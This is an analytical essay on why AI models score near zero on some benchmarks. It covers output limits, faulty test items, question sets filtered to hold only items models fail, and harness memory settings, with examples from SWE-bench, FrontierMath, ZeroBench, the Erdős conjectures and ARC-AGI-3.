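In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested the output-limit explanation on Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks. They allowed 30,000 tokens, and no answer was long enough to be cut off. Scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models still fell to near zero by eight disks, with or without reasoning. They ran each test only once, so the exact number of disks at which the models failed is uncertain.

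*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for only a few moves at a time. Each request started from the position the model had reached in the previous one. In ten trials at each size, Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. It also wrote less per request on the puzzles it could not solve. Since no single reply had to be long, the length of the full solution cannot explain either result.

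On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini solved the three-pair puzzle with little effort, using Apple's prompts with small changes. Apple's reply had relied on other models failing that puzzle. Gemini also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but this is less impressive than it sounds because one pair can stay with the boat, taking another pair across each time and coming back for the next. Nobody is ever separated from their own agent, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work and there is no such simple pattern.

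The Tower of Hanoi failures at eight disks were therefore real for models run this way. The River Crossing failures at six or more pairs gave no evidence about models, and those at three pairs depended on the model tested. Apple's results showed weaknesses in particular models but were not enough to support a claim about fundamental barriers.

### A million moves, one at a time

In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* described MAKER, a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. According to the paper, a model that has to get every step right will almost surely fail if the task is long enough. MAKER therefore asks for only one move in each model call. It discards replies that show signs of an error and keeps asking until one move is a set number of votes ahead of any other.

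Voting works because a small increase in the required lead makes mistakes far rarer. If each vote is independent and right 99% of the time, and all the wrong votes agree (the worst case), the chance that the wrong move gets k votes ahead first is 1/(1 + 99^k). With a lead of three, about one move in 970,000 goes wrong, and the system solves the 20-disk puzzle about a third of the time. With a lead of four, it succeeds about 99% of the time.

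Taking one move at a time was not enough without such checks. Su and colleagues had also tried it, with a tool that blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each legal one. Their models did worse than when they wrote the whole solution at once, because they got stuck in loops. The tool could not detect legal moves that made no progress.

The million-move solution shows that the zeros were a limit of the method. A model that cannot write a thousand correct moves in one answer may still be reliable enough to make a million of them with voting. The solution doesn't show that a model can plan a 20-disk solution by itself, because choosing each move by a short rule takes almost no planning. The smallest disk moves every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns between, only one legal move leaves it where it is.

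### From 0.08% to 93.18% with the same model

The output-limit explanation was wrong for eight disks, but a limit on answer length can produce a near-zero score by itself. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, showed this with Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Verma varied the maximum number of tokens in an answer and kept the model, prompts and scoring the same.

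| Maximum tokens per answer | Answers that hit the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

The 0.08% score represents one correct answer. Someone who saw only that score would think the model could not solve arithmetic word problems, even though it could solve more than nine in ten.

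No sensible tester would choose an eight-token limit for this test, but a limit that suits one generation of models can be too short for the next. When Verma switched on Qwen's reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all of them on reasoning and never reached its answer. Accuracy was 8.4%, compared with 51.55% at the same limit without reasoning. A tester who kept an old limit could therefore get low scores from successive models even as they improved, and might conclude that reasoning makes a model worse.

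This problem is easy to detect. Verma recommends reporting the share of answers that hit the token limit alongside every score. That share was 100% in the eight-token run, so its score was almost useless as evidence about the model. No answers hit the limit in Su and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi runs, so those failures needed another explanation.

A model's score can also depend on how the grading program finds the final answer in the model's text. Verma scored one fixed set of answers with three rules for picking out the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

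### SWE-bench Verified

Faulty items are harder to notice in a benchmark that seems to work overall. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code, and has to write a change that fixes the problem. The change is accepted if it passes hidden tests, which were mostly written for the original human fix.

OpenAI knew that some of these problems were unfair. In 2024 it had experts review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI was using the benchmark to help track potentially dangerous capabilities, and it warned at the time that a flawed evaluation could underestimate or overestimate a model's performance in important risk categories.

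Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of these problems had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

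In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, one problem is based on a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three separate issues. The tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

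Three experts had already reviewed each problem without catching these faults. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the benchmark when its models fail, but anyone can check the examples it published.

### Why faulty problems collect among the failures

The audit covered only problems that o3 tended to fail, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the 500. The faulty share is much higher among the failures because models learn to solve the sound problems but still fail most of the faulty ones.

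Suppose a benchmark has 500 problems, 50 of which no model can pass because they are faulty. The table shows what happens as models get better at the other 450.

| Sound problems solved | Problems still unsolved | Share of unsolved problems that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 10% |
| 50% | 275 | 18% |
| 90% | 95 | 53% |
| 98% | 59 | 85% |

The benchmark hasn't changed, but models now solve nearly all of its sound problems. A problem that remains unsolved is therefore probably faulty, whereas earlier it was probably sound. This makes the last few problems that every model fails poor evidence of a capability limit, unless someone has checked them.

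Anthropic similarly advises people who build tests that a task is most likely broken if a leading model fails it in all of 100 attempts. That conclusion is justified only if the model does well on comparable tasks. The rule would be a bad one for problems that testers chose because models fail them.

Anthropic also suggests writing a reference solution for each task, to prove that at least one answer can pass. This would have exposed the River Crossing puzzles with six pairs, which have no solution, but it would have missed the faults in SWE-bench, where every problem already has a human fix that passes the tests. The tests reject other correct fixes, so someone has to look at the failed answers to find the fault.

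### Passing a problem without solving it

A model can sometimes pass a faulty problem if it has information about what the tests check. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI, its developer, had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't clearly specified in the task description. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the detail that the project had added such a parameter at about version 4.1. The project's code and release notes are public, and the model probably learned about the change from them in training.

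OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some fixes from memory. A first success after years of zeros therefore needs checking too, because the model may have seen the answer in training rather than gained the ability.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.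 According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index.

Some of these faults let an incomplete fix pass because the tests check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, which leaves about 25% with faults that should make a correct solution fail. The best score was 80.3%, higher than the roughly 75% a model could reach without passing any of those tasks. Models must therefore have passed at least some of them, perhaps by guessing the project's conventions or remembering the original fix. A "broken" task here is one whose result is hard to interpret, whether the model passes or fails.

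## ZeroBench, FrontierMath and open problems: tests chosen because models fail

As models learned to solve the sound problems in SWE-bench Verified, faulty problems made up a growing share of the failures. Some other benchmarks start with only questions that current models fail. Their developers test candidate questions on those models and discard any that a model gets right, so the same models score zero on the rest whether or not they have a lasting capability limit.

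Suppose a student answers 930 of a teacher's 1,000 questions correctly. The teacher makes a new exam from the other 70 and reports the student's score on it as 0%. The report is true, but a student who answered only 100 questions correctly would also score 0% on an exam made from her own mistakes.

In the earlier worked example, five zeros raised the probability of a limit because they were about six times as probable with a limit as without one. When the authors choose questions that guarantee a zero, that zero is certain whether or not there is a limit, so it should leave the probability unchanged.

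The first rise from zero can be misleading too. Suppose the student always gets 900 of the questions right, gets another 60 right half the time, and never gets the last 40. On the first test she will miss about 30 of the uncertain questions and all 40 of the impossible ones, and these 70 make up the new exam. If she sits that exam the next day, having learned nothing, she will get about 15 right, or 21%. Models also vary from one run to the next, so a model can rise above zero on a filtered benchmark without having improved.

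Scores from models that the authors did not use to filter the questions are better evidence, especially when those models came out later. The number of candidate questions the authors had to discard is also evidence of how hard it was to find questions that models fail.

### ZeroBench

ZeroBench is a set of difficult questions about images. Roberts and colleagues released it in February 2025, calling it "an impossible visual benchmark" for the models of the time. They kept only questions that leading models had failed, and every model they tested scored zero.

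They also wrote easier subquestions about parts of the main questions, and models scored above zero on these from the start. In an invented example, a main question might show a crowded shop shelf and ask for the total price of everything with a red label after a discount. The subquestions might ask how many red labels there are, what one of them reads and how large the discount is. A model must get every part right to answer the main question, so the subquestions can show improvement that doesn't appear in the main score. *ZEROBench-Sub*, from the score-tracking site LLM Stats, lists subquestion scores for five models, the highest being 36.2% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

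Later scores on the main questions depend heavily on how testers count success. Five-out-of-five reliability requires all five attempts to be right, whereas pass@5 requires only one. According to a comment on Manifold's play-money prediction market *What will be the best score (5/5 reliability) on ZeroBench*, Google's Gemini 3 scored 19% on pass@5 in November 2025, up from a previous best of 10%, and 5% on five-out-of-five reliability, up from 3%.

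If both figures come from the same five attempts, Gemini got 5% of the questions right every time and another 14% between one and four times out of five. Its average score on a single attempt would then be between about 8% and 16%. Both figures are valid, but someone who compared one model's pass@5 with another's reliability could see a large improvement or decline where there was none. Runs in which a model may use tools, for example to crop and enlarge part of an image, need a separate column for the same reason.

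By October 2026 the only pass@5 score listed on AnotherWrapper's *Zerobench Main Pass At 5* was 23%, for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, so stronger models may have done better. Models had begun scoring above zero within months, but progress since then looks much slower than on ARC-AGI-2.

### Hard programming problems and a forecast

Authors can also choose problems that people find hard, without considering what models can do. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collected 584 programming contest problems and sorted them by their ratings on the contest site Codeforces. A contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own. The Hard tier contains problems rated above 3,000, which more than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve.

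All 20 models scored 0% on Hard problems in June 2025. The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 53.5% of the Medium ones. Versions of o4-mini still solved no Hard problems when given up to ten attempts at the lower settings and up to three at the highest. These zeros are better evidence than ZeroBench's because they were not guaranteed in advance.

The zero scores were still roughly what one would expect from the models' other results. Under the rating system, a contestant rated r solves a problem rated d with probability 1/(1 + 10^((d − r)/400)). Zheng and colleagues estimated o4-mini-high's rating at 2,116, which gives it a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3,000 and a lower chance on anything harder. A human contestant with that rating would probably have scored zero too.

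The models in these tests also had no tools, so they could not compile a program or try it on the sample inputs, as human contestants do. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2,719 for o4-mini with tools and repeated attempts, which by the same formula gives it a 17% chance of solving a problem rated 3,000. The formula assumes that a model's success falls with difficulty in the same way as a person's, which is doubtful because the models' ability varied more between kinds of problem. But the estimate suggests that a system with tools and repeated attempts could already have solved a few Hard problems.

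Zheng and colleagues found that models did well on problems they could solve by combining standard techniques and badly when a solution depended on noticing one unexpected fact. Training models to reason helped little with the second kind, and on game theory problems Claude did slightly worse with reasoning than without it. The researchers left open whether chain-of-thought methods have an inherent limit here or whether performance would jump once reasoning improved past some threshold.

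Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record) to predict the best score on Hard problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

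The Hard set had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post, so GPT-5.2's 33% was five problems and the median forecast for 2026 was about two. A model with a true success rate of 14% would get five or more right about 5% of the time. The exact 95% confidence interval for five out of 15 is 12% to 62%, so GPT-5.2's result is weak evidence about how many Hard problems it would solve in general.

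The forecast was for the best score that any model would reach, so a lucky result counts as much as any other. As more models take a 15-problem test, the best score will rise by chance alone, and forecasters should have allowed for this.

The same commenter adds that when the panel was asked, four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. By that count, GPT-5.2 solved only two problems that none of them had. That makes the advance look less abrupt, but it also counts against the forecast, since pooling the models' results would have shown that 20% of the problems were already solvable.

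### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, and the answers are usually large numbers or complicated expressions that a model is very unlikely to guess. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to early graduate level or beyond. Tier 4 has the hardest problems, some of which would take a specialist several days to solve.

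The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. On 16 July, Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that o4-mini had solved three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private (6.3%), and that most other leading models had scored 0%. Later results come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the online encyclopedia AgentWiki, and QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

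| Date | System | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% (17% over two runs) |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (corrected set) |

The last score corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set. Astra then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

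The 48% shows how much the surrounding system matters, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 19% on its own. GPT-5.4 Pro's results don't suggest that OpenAI's access to the problems explains the rise. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI held back. That difference isn't statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if access had helped.

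On 9 May 2026, traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave about a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. A model reached that score four months later.

### Problems that no model had solved

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) tries to estimate how much of Tiers 1 to 3 the models of that time could solve with enough attempts. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on all 290 private problems 32 times. GPT-5 solved 29% of them in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less, from 5.4 percentage points at first to 1.5 at the end, so Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never get past 50%.

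When Epoch AI added every other run it had on file, from several developers' models, the share of problems solved at least once rose to 57%, or 165. Epoch AI guessed that repeating all these runs indefinitely would raise the share to at most 70%. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach for current models.

Epoch AI also checked its estimate that GPT-5 alone would stay below 50%. It gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them. By the rule of three, 100 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 3% on each problem. The 32 earlier failures can't simply be added to the count, because Epoch chose the problems partly on the basis of those failures.

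Epoch AI acknowledged that such a test cannot distinguish a success rate of zero from a small one. Epoch AI would still count a ten-step problem as within reach if the model got each step right half the time, and so solved it about once in 1,024 attempts. But 100 fresh attempts at each of ten such problems would all fail about 38% of the time. The test did rule out a large supply of problems that GPT-5 could solve if given somewhat more attempts, which was its main purpose.

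The allowance for errors turned out to be the weakest part of the estimate that 20% of the problems were out of reach. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected set. The changelog on *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and five removed problems in Tiers 1 to 3, together 43% of the original 300 and more than four times the allowance. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, together 38% of the original 50.

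Some errors caused false zeros, though not every error makes a problem impossible to pass. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the organization found a fault in its grading of one Tier 4 problem, which several models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, had already solved.

If every error made a problem impossible to solve, errors could account for all of the 43% of Tier 1 to 3 problems that no model had solved by October 2025. The true share must be lower, but finding it would require a count of the faulty problems among those 125 unsolved ones, where faults tend to be more common for the reason seen in SWE-bench. Without that count, the estimate that 20% of the problems were too hard has little support.

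If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had been impossible as written, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the original set. Some of the jump from 48% to 97.6% may therefore be due to the corrections, though a model would still have had to solve many more problems to improve that much.

Progress on Tier 4 does not refute Epoch AI's estimate, which concerned easier tiers and the models of October 2025. Epoch AI projected that a model would reach 70% on Tiers 1 to 3 in the first half of 2026, and it proposed a useful way to interpret such a rise. Gains on problems that some model had already solved at least once would mainly show that models had become more reliable, while gains on problems that no model had ever solved would be better evidence of a new capability. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 could have come entirely from previously solved problems, but on Tier 4 it also solved a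 problem that no earlier model had solved.

### Problems that nobody had solved

By December 2026, models had scored above zero on ZeroBench, LiveCodeBench Pro's Hard problems and FrontierMath Tier 4. The most prominent remaining zeros are on problems that people haven't solved either, so there is no known solution to show that these problems can be solved. Some may have no solution in the form that the test requires.

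That risk is greatest when a model has to produce a particular object that may not exist, such as a graph with certain properties. Epoch AI released a benchmark of this kind, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in January 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of it at first, according to Garry's List. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems cannot be solved in the required form, so models would keep scoring zero on those problems however much they improved.

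*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reduces this risk by accepting either a proof or a disproof. The benchmark has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult from 652 that were open in August 2026. A model must write its answer in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Because either answer counts, a conjecture has no solution only if the mathematical rules Lean uses can neither prove nor disprove it.

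Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also solved a third in the same run, but at a cost of $405. The testers had metered its work at an older model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's, which turned out to be about twice as high. This allowed Astra to exceed the $300 budget, so the testers left the third solution out of the score, though it could have counted if OpenAI's prices had been lower.

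Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports further attempts by Astra, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Counting these as well, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
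| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that with n numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that the fraction can be arbitrarily small. The conjecture is therefore false, and nobody could have proved it. If a test had accepted only proofs of the conjectures, scores on problems 1 and 74 would have stayed at zero permanently.

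### The zeros that remain

Astra left 63 of the 68 conjectures unsolved in the results that Epoch AI published on 1 September 2026. It completed between two and five attempts at 56 of them, 172 in all. This is very little evidence about any one conjecture, since three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. The results are more informative about the group, because three attempts would miss a problem like 548, which Astra solved in one of three attempts, only about 30% of the time. Since Astra solved two such problems, about one more would be expected among the unsolved. There could be many more that Astra would solve once in a hundred attempts, but each attempt costs several hundred dollars and nobody has looked for them.

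The other four models' scores of zero do not show that they were clearly worse than Astra, which scored 3%. With one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, a score of zero is compatible with an average success rate of up to 4.3%. Problems 74 and 126 are better evidence of a difference, because Astra solved them in all ten of its attempts while each of the other models failed its one attempt at each.

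Selection also affected Bloom's list, although he did not filter out problems by testing these models. He chose from problems still open in August 2026, after many people had tried to solve Erdős problems with AI. He estimated that AI had already solved three to five problems of similar importance, and those could not appear on the list. The older models would probably have scored better on a list made a year earlier.

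The Lean requirement can hide successes too. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, its argument took 18 pages. Writing it in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the argument relied on. A model could therefore find a correct solution and still score zero because it ran out of money while writing the solution in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability.

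UQ, a set of 500 unanswered questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, still produces a different kind of zero. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with about three million questions and kept those that had attracted interest but gone unanswered for at least two years. GPT-4o then tried each remaining question, and the researchers dropped any whose answer another model judged more than 40% likely to be correct. This selection ensured low scores, though a few answerable questions could remain.

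No answer key exists, so an automatic checker first looks for errors and people then examine the answers that pass. At first, no model had a verified solution. OpenAI's o3-pro was the first to get any, with at least four. Overall, answers to 144 questions passed the automatic check. People examined 91 of these questions and confirmed correct answers to ten. A common fault was citing references that do not exist.

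GPT-5, a later model, still has no verified solutions on the June 2026 leaderboard in UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, although its answers to 88 questions passed the automatic check. If those answers were right as often as the ones Nie and colleagues had people check, about ten would be correct. Few people have the knowledge and time to check a claimed solution to an obscure problem in mathematics or physics. Because the zero counts only confirmed answers, it reflects a limit of the test until someone checks them.

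The 63 Erdős conjectures are a better test of future models because Bloom fixed the list in advance and a computer can check every answer. If later models keep failing, however, the cause could be the difficulty of the mathematics, the work of writing it in Lean or the budget. Failures on the five solved conjectures would be easier to interpret. For example, a model that cannot solve problem 74 is failing at something another model has done in Lean for $47.

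## ARC-AGI-3: a near-zero score that depended on memory settings

Every game in ARC-AGI-3 is known to be solvable, unlike the unsolved Erdős conjectures, some of which may have no answer that a model could give in Lean. At least two members of the public finished each game on a first attempt, but the best model scored under 1% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The main difference was how much of the model's earlier thinking each harness preserved.

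### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 short turn-based games, of which 25 are public. ARC Prize scores commercial models on a "semi-private" set of 55 hidden ones. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. In the game ar25, for example, a key that moves a blue shape three cells to the left also moves an orange shape three cells to the right. A player who realises that the shapes mirror each other can start to plan. In the next level, the mirror line can also be moved.

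*ARC-AGI-3*, the test's technical report, says that each game has at least six levels and that the first is deliberately easy. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. Many players did not complete the games they tried. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists ten players for the game vc33, of whom six finished all seven levels and one finished none.

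### How real progress can score near zero

ARC Prize scores a model by how few actions it needs compared with people. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score. If the typical person who completes a level takes *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, the model gets (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a level that takes people 10 actions. A model that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and so do all the levels after it, because the player has to complete them in order.

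The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, with each level's number as its weight. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, so the first level is worth 1/21 of the score and the sixth is worth 6/21. The total score is the average over all games. The table shows the total score for a player who gets equally far in every game, assuming every game has six levels.

| Levels completed in every game | Same number of actions as people | Twice as many | Five times as many |
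|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.19% |
| First three | 29% | 7.1% | 1.1% |
| All six | 100% | 25% | 4% |

A score of 0.5% could therefore come from a player who finishes the first level of every game in about three times as many actions as people need, or from one who matches people on the first level of one game in ten and gets nowhere in the others. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of two games, scoring 2.04% on ka59 and 0.15% on ar25.

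To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible because a level completed that slowly would earn less than 4% anyway, but a stopped model also can't score on any later level. A model that worked out the rules slowly on the first level, and would then have played as well as people, would get zero for the game instead of about 95%. This probably mattered little at launch, because models that got through a first level often misunderstood the second.

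### From 0.50% to 62.7%

The scores below come from the technical report, the analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and three later ARC Prize announcements: *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date (2026) | Model | Semi-private score | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | original |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | original |
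| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | original |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | revised |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | revised |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | revised |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | revised |

All seven runs used what ARC Prize now calls its Standard harness, a minimal set-up that gives the model no tools and carries its visible replies forward from turn to turn. But the prompt changed partway through. The original told the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. In June, ARC Prize reported that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, had replied with only an action such as "ACTION1", so they had no notes to read later. It reworded the prompt to invite notes but did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost an estimated $40,000.

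The March and September scores are therefore not fully comparable. But the new prompt can't account for most of the rise, because the Claude models had been writing notes all along and had also scored below 1%.

The original human baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Soon after launch, ARC Prize replaced this with the median player, an easier standard. The April version of the technical report already defines the score by the median, so its launch figures presumably use the median too.

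Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 62.7% is fairer, although the two runs may have had different budgets. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000, while Astra's run cost $26,098. If the limit applied to Sol, some of the gap in scores could be due to spending.

Several later models have scored above 95% in ARC Prize's results list, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. The list shows GPT-6 at 99.95%, its score with the more generous harness, so the later results should not be compared with the 62.7% figure. Other new models still score near zero. Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scored 0.17% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November despite getting 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2.

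Scores on the older tests were much less useful for predicting ARC-AGI-3 results than ARC-AGI-1 scores had been for predicting ARC-AGI-2 results. GPT-5.6 had already reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's games.

### What ARC Prize saw in the replays

While scores were still near zero, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. It wrote a winning strategy for each public game, used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and had a person check the findings.

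The most common failure was to identify what a control did but not its purpose in the game. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture. Both models also mistook the games for familiar ones. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout.

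A model could also finish a level with a wrong theory of how the game worked. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly treating a click as a way to teleport its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but Opus kept to the teleport theory and never recovered.

ARC Prize concluded that Opus committed too firmly to wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 had trouble committing to any. On ar25, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize expected agents to fail in similar ways on unfamiliar websites and office software.

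These observations are useful, but they don't establish the cause. A model that lost its reasoning after every move would also be likely to waver as GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the scored runs, so ARC Prize based its analysis on separate runs in a mode that drew out fuller descriptions. Lost reasoning is a less natural explanation for Opus, which persisted in its mistakes.

Replays also require a good deal of interpretation. According to the analysis, Opus 4.7 had correctly read the mirrored movement in ar25 by step 4. In its June announcement, ARC Prize contrasted Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 and said that Opus 4.7 took 136 actions to get through that level by brute force and never stated the rule. The two accounts may concern different runs, but they give opposite impressions of what the model understood.

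### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, five days after Opus 5 took the record, looked for the cause of the low score in the harness. It points out that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them.

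The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 pictures. People take about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of vc33, so a model playing at that pace would lose the start of the level from its history before finishing.

OpenAI ran the games through its own programming interface, which keeps the model's private reasoning and replaces an overlong history with a summary (*compaction*). Sol scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. That is far below 100% because the baseline for each level counts only people who completed it, and the formula heavily penalises slow players.

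The experiment shows that the memory settings had lowered Sol's score, but OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings, so the effect of each is unclear. The result also doesn't show that Sol was better than Opus 5, despite The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the semi-private ones, where Sol had scored only 7.8% with the official harness. If the settings raised that score by the same factor as on the public games, Sol would get about 22%.

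OpenAI did not test GPT-5.5 this way either. The same factor would raise its score from 0.43% to only about 1.2%, although the effect could well be different for a model that barely made progress.

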